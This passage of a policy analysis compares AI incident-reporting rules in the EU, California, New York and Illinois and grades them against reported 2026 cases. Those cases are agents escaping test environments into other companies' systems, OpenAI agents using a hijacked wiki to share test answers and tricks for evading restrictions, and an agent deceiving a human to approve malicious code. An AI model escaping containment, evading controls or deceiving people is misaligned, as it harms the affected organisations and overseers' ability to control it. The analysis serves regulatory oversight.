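If reviewers returned every three years and took a year to report, a change that happened at a random time would wait an average of 18 months for the next review and another 12 for the report. If a small permanent staff instead checked a short list of facts every quarter, and a team could examine a problem in eight weeks, the total wait would average about three and a half months.

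The quarterly list should contain facts that are easy to verify: amendments to the law, the number of leading models the law covers, the regulator's staff and budget, and how quickly developers reported incidents. The permanent staff should collect these facts themselves where they can, because governments rarely volunteer bad news.

Some events should trigger a review automatically. Reasonable candidates are a severe incident at a developer the jurisdiction supervises, a cut in the regulator's powers, and a developer's refusal to let independent evaluators in. Aviation already works partly like this. ICAO can require a government to answer questions between audits. After a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport the plane had left, without waiting for an international finding.

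If any member could demand an event-driven review, rivals could use these reviews to harass each other, but members might never agree to review a powerful country if a majority had to approve. Setting the conditions for a review in advance would avoid both problems. A government could still escape review by defining "severe incident" narrowly, so the club would have to write the definition.

| Design | What it helps with | Main weakness | When it could start |
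|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers drawn by lot, with a limit per bloc | Friendly or hostile teams | Nearly every reviewer's country still depends on the leading developers | As soon as there is a roster of 20 or 30 officials |
| Test results shared in confidence | Commercial and military secrets | Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, and each recipient could leak | After institutes have practised on closed models |
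| Standing monitoring between full reviews | Fast change and scarce staff | It catches only what is on the list | At once, from public documents |
| Reviews triggered by events | Fast change and sudden failures | Governments will argue about whether the event counts | Once the club has agreed on definitions |

Standing monitoring is the best place to begin because it needs no permission. A club could monitor American states or China from published sources before either had agreed to anything. This monitoring would miss whatever is not public, and the permanent staff would have to say so in each report.

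### The sceptics' case

A government can refuse to let foreigners inspect anything it calls a matter of national security, and it could make that claim about many AI systems. The 2023 proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. That exclusion is hard to apply because a company can sell the same model to hospitals and to an army. Once a model has military uses, its home government may treat the test results as secret even though millions of people use the product.

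The nuclear precedent is also discouraging because, as Trager and colleagues point out, international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. A similar bargain in AI would let the United States and China review other countries without being reviewed themselves. Reviewers can't force a government to open its files, but they could limit the damage by printing "not reviewed" beside each subject it withheld, along with the number of models affected, and by giving no overall grade when the gaps were large.

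The other objection is that a weak certificate could do more harm than none, because governments that rely on it would stop checking for themselves, much as foreign regulators relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The technical basis for an AI certificate is also poor. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute as stating that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

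The harm a certificate does depends on which checks it replaces. Suppose a home regulator misses 20 of every 100 dangerous flaws, and an importing country's tests catch half of those, so 10 get through. If the importing country stops testing because the home regulator has a certificate, all 20 get through. The review would have to halve the number of flaws the home regulator misses to keep the total at 10. No peer review described here has evidence of an effect that large.

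The sceptics' argument holds against a certificate that replaces foreign testing, but it is much weaker against a published review that changes nobody's legal duties. If such a review showed that a foreign regulator had never questioned a developer's safety claims, a government reading it would probably test more. Reviewers could make that more likely by listing what they had not checked. The sceptics could still answer that busy officials will treat any good grade as a certificate, whatever its caveats.

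## A worked comparison of rules on reporting AI safety incidents

A review that changes nobody's legal duties could begin with incident reporting. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have short rules on it, and the escapes of AI agents in 2026 provide real cases to test them on. Suppose officials from Canada, Japan and Singapore do this review from public documents. Their countries depend on American models, but none of them is awaiting an assessment of its own rules.

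### Scope and standard

The team starts with a scoping note.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Subject | Developers' duty to report serious incidents to a public authority |
| Jurisdictions | The EU, California, New York and Illinois |
| Standard | Commitment 9 of the EU Code of Practice |
| Cut-off date | 1 December 2026 |
| Rules that count | Binding rules in force by then, or enacted and due to start within six months |
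| Left out | Whether developers obey, and what officials do with the reports |

New York's law reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and Illinois's followed in July. Both laws start on 1 January 2027, so this comparison includes them.

The Code is the best available standard because it sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm. A company that signs it must report within two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP. For serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, it has 15 days. The time runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and a reasonable suspicion about the model's role is enough (ALLAI, 2025). The report must cover the chain of events, the root cause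 and the corrective measures (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

One objection to using the Code as the standard is that it comes from the EU, one of the jurisdictions under review. The OECD's common reporting framework is a neutral alternative, and the European Commission (2025) wants its rules on incidents in high-risk AI systems to match that framework where possible. But the framework describes what to record about an incident and sets no deadlines for companies. Using the Code also doesn't guarantee the EU a top grade, because the Code is voluntary and the binding rule, Article 55 of the AI Act, only requires developers to report "without undue delay".

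### The rules side by side

| | EU (Code and AI Act) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| What counts | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four |
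| When the time starts | When the company becomes aware | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident happened, or has grounds to believe so | When the developer has grounds to believe so |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
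| Follow-up reports | Required | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 24-hour warning goes to the police or whichever authority suits the danger, not necessarily to the office that receives the ordinary reports.

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any of these:

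1. Somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. It must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
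3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under California's law, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that is reportable without any harm. Reviewers who worked from summaries could easily misread the law's scope. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as covering a loss of control that causes "major property damage", but the enacted text covers only death and bodily injury. An agent that wrecked a company's servers might be reportable according to that summary, but under the statute it would be reportable only if the damage passed $1 billion or the model had also deceived its developer.

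The penalties also apply to fewer companies than the duty to report. All three states require every frontier developer to report, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Gaps and stricter points

The state laws fall furthest short of the Code in their definition of a reportable incident. The Code covers a cybersecurity breach, a power cut or a damaged business if it is serious. The state laws cover it only if it is a catastrophe or involves one of the other three categories.

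California's deadline also leaves a gap for the worst cyber incidents, allowing 15 days where the Code allows two or five. A 2024 bill would have set a 72-hour limit, but the governor vetoed it. New York and Illinois are one day slower than the Code on critical infrastructure and faster on everything else. New York's deadline is ambiguous because its law gives two starting points joined by "or". A developer that had good grounds for suspicion on Monday and reached a formal conclusion on Friday might argue that its 72 hours began on Friday. Illinois avoided the problem by keeping only the earlier starting point.

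None of the states requires a developer to explain the cause of an incident or describe its response. New York's office may add such a requirement by regulation, but the team gives no credit for rules the office has not yet written. New York's law also covers only models that a developer builds, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it does not cover an unreleased model that runs only in California. The team counts the states' higher compute threshold as a gap here too.

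The states are stricter than the Code in three ways. They require the 24-hour warning, they count some deception that harms nobody as an incident, and they clearly cover models that a developer uses only internally. Their reporting forms must record whether an incident involved internal use.

New York's office may also pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which could include the AI Office in Brussels. California and Illinois list only their own state bodies and the federal government as recipients.

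### An agent that leaves its test environment

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

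Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, had found all three by 24 July, and told the organisations on 27 July. The models wrongly believed they were still in a simulation.

If the Code applied, these incidents would probably be serious cybersecurity breaches, and Anthropic's report would have been due by 29 July. The state deadlines would have been 27 July in New York and Illinois, had their laws been in force, and 8 August in California. But the incidents probably do not qualify for reporting in any of the three states, assuming that nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for reporting is deception, and models that think they are taking part in an exercise are not deceiving their developer. OpenAI's case comes closer to qualifying because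 its models broke through a barrier, though it is debatable whether exploiting a software flaw is a "deceptive technique". The model must also be above the states' compute threshold, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has suggested that the model that attacked Hugging Face was not.

In all four regimes, the reporting period starts when the company learns something about an incident. No deadline ran between April and July because Anthropic had not yet looked. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to track incidents through outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and to let users report them. The state laws let members of the public report incidents but do not require developers to search for them.

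The EU's difficulty is more basic, because its rules may not cover such tests at all. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exempts the companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the duties in Article 55 start when a model reaches the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released.

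On the wording alone, the companies have the better case for unreleased models. The other side can argue that an agent inside another company's live systems is being tested in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover. But the Act uses that phrase for trials that somebody deliberately runs outside a laboratory, and both companies believed their tests were contained. The Code expects developers to manage risks during development too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but a voluntary code cannot widen the law. Anthropic's position is less secure, since two of its three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. If either model was already on the market when it escaped, the exclusion is much harder to claim.

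The Commission has moved slowly toward testing the point. Its officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's inquiries. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations as early as December. The July disclosures also came days before the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August, which gives the companies another point to dispute.

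### A serious misuse by a customer

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into an electricity company. The gang directs the model at every step and causes $2 billion of damage, but nobody is hurt. The Code requires a report within five days, or two if the disruption is irreversible.

None of the three states would clearly require a report. The damage is large enough, but their definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the gang was overseeing it. If the gang had left the model to carry out the same attack by itself, all three would require a report. A state could argue that a model tricked into helping criminals has evaded its developer's control, but that goes beyond the ordinary meaning of those words.

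The result changes if the gang wants a poison instead and the model gives it expert help with a chemical weapon. Suppose 60 people become seriously ill but survive. The Code and California both allow 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If others were in immediate danger, all three states would also require the developer to warn an authority within 24 hours. With 40 victims instead of 60, only the Code would require a report.

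### A near miss

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki. Over two months they wrote roughly 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. According to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, they swapped answers to test questions and tricks for getting past the restrictions on them. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment.

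Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm, so the incident fits none of the Code's categories and has no clear deadline. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission anyway. A Commission spokesman confirmed this but would not give the date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

The state laws might do better here. Agents that share tricks for evading their restrictions come close to the deception category, which requires no harm. If that category applied, a report would be due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the developer would have to accept that its agents had been deceptive and that catastrophic risk was materially higher, and it could dispute both if it didn't want to report.

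A British test shows how narrow the category is. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, according to Euronext. In the worst run, Anthropic's agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it. This was deception, but the state laws cover only deception "against the frontier developer". If the person the agent tried to fool worked elsewhere, no report would be due.

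| Case | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters outside systems, nobody hurt | 5 days, if the rules cover internal tests | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Supervised cyberattack, $2 billion in damage | 2 or 5 days | No report | No report |
| Poisoning, 60 seriously ill | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Poisoning, 40 seriously ill | 15 days | No report | No report |
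| Agents occupy an abandoned wiki | No clear deadline | 15 days, if it counts as deception | 72 hours, if it counts as deception |

### The grades, and how easily they move

Under the Basel rules the EU is "largely compliant". Its law contains the duty to report and the penalty, but the deadlines and the contents of a report come from the voluntary Code. This gap has limited impact, because a developer that missed the Code's deadline by weeks would struggle to show that it had reported without undue delay.

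The team grades the three states "partially non-compliant", the third of four grades, which the Basel Committee called "materially non-compliant" until October 2025. The gap is already significant because agents entered the systems of four organisations in 2026, and the state definition would probably have missed most or all of those incidents. The team rejects the lowest grade because each state has a working duty to report, a recipient for the reports and a fine. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois do not raise the grade, because under the Basel method stricter rules on one point cannot make up for gaps on another.

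The research exemption does not affect the EU's grade. The Code implements the AI Act and has the same outer limit, so EU law does not deviate from the standard on this point. A team that looked only for deviations would miss what may be the most important weakness in the European rules.

| Method | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code as the standard, Basel rules | Largely compliant | Partially non-compliant | Partially non-compliant | Partially non-compliant |
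| EU Code, any stricter point can offset a gap | Largely compliant | Partially non-compliant | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| EU Code, stricter points offset only gaps on the same harm | Largely compliant | Partially non-compliant | Partially non-compliant | Partially non-compliant |
| Illinois law as the standard, Basel rules | Partially non-compliant | Largely compliant | Compliant | Compliant |

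Under loose offsetting, reviewers could raise the grades of New York and Illinois for their 72-hour deadline. California's grade would stay the same, because its slow deadline is itself a gap. Under the stricter offsetting that the EU applied to American clearing houses, no grade would change, because a fast deadline for reporting a mass poisoning does not help anyone learn about a hacked company.

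Changing the standard has a bigger effect. Measured against Illinois's law, the EU falls to the third grade because it requires no 24-hour warning, has no clear duty to report harmless deception, and allows 15 days to report where Illinois allows three. California differs mainly on the deadline, and its 24-hour rule covers the most urgent cases. New York gets the top grade if the team takes its deadline to run from whichever of its two starting points comes first.

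The EU therefore has the best grade of the four under its own Code and the worst under Illinois's law, though both results follow from a careful reading of the same texts. Basel reviewers avoid this problem because the members agreed on the standard before anyone was graded. Governments would need to do the same for AI before they could treat the ranking as more than a by-product of the method. The individual findings are more reliable, because whichever text the team starts from, it will find that the state laws don't cover most hacks and that the Code has no clear rule for near misses.

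### Following a federal rule instead

All three state laws let a developer report under a federal rule that a state agency has designated as "substantially equivalent" or stricter. The rule can be a law, a regulation or just a guidance document, and the developer has to declare that it will follow the rule.

California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office may designate a federal rule by adopting a regulation, but they do not have to. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must designate any qualifying rules on its website after consulting the attorney general. Designating rules on a website is quicker than adopting a regulation, but gives the public less opportunity to object.

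A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it has violated state law, and the state attorney general can seek the usual fines. The state could therefore enforce federal guidance that the federal government cannot. Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance recommending reports within 72 hours, and California designates it. A large developer that opts in and reports after ten days has broken no federal law, but California could fine it up to $1 million, even though a ten-day report would have met the state's ordinary deadline.

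The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. The California and Illinois clauses lack this safeguard, so either state could accept a federal rule and then receive no more reports.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* gives a legal reason for the clauses. A court may find that a federal law displaces state law even if Congress did not say so, and a state that accepts compliance with the federal law leaves less conflict for the court to resolve. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law, so the clauses remain untried.

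### The EU's deadlines under the states' test

Suppose the three clauses also covered foreign rules, and a developer asked to follow the EU Code instead.

| Incident | EU Code | Compared with California | Compared with New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 13 days faster | 1 day faster |
| Other serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 days faster | 2 days slower |
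| Serious harm to health | 15 days | The same | 12 days slower |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | Weaker | Weaker |
| Deception without harm | No clear deadline | Weaker | Weaker |

New York would have good reason to refuse, since a 15-day reporting deadline is hard to call substantially equivalent to a three-day one. Illinois would refuse for the same reason, and because the Code's outside evaluations are not the audits Illinois requires.

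The Code matches or beats California's ordinary deadline for every type of harm and covers many more incidents, so an official might accept it overall. But the clause would then treat the developer as complying with the entire reporting section, including the duty to warn the police within 24 hours of a threat to life, a protection that the Code does not replace. A better clause would allow conditions, so that the state could accept the EU deadlines and keep the 24-hour warning.

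The EU missed the top grade in the peer review because the Code is voluntary, but that would not matter for an equivalence decision in California. Guidance documents qualify under the clauses, and a developer that opted in would make the Code enforceable against itself there. A jurisdiction can therefore recognise a text as equivalent even if a peer review would mark it down, provided a breach has consequences in that jurisdiction.

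### Questions the texts leave open

The team cannot tell from these documents whether developers report what they should. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by the start of 2029. All three will contain only anonymous totals, so a reader could not check whether a particular company had reported a particular event, or how many incidents went unreported.

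It is also unclear whether anyone would notice an unreported incident. Outside researchers discovered the German wiki, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit. According to Fortune (2026), in July 2026 the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies and opening a channel for whistleblowers. The channel may prove more useful than the extra staff when a company doesn't report an incident.

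The Code also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts that this will hold in practice. The state laws have no such provision, though they keep reports out of public records. The Commission is now deciding whether to investigate two companies that disclosed their own incidents. Fining them for the escapes would give other developers a reason to search their records less thoroughly than Anthropic did, while fining only late or incomplete reports would give them a reason to search.
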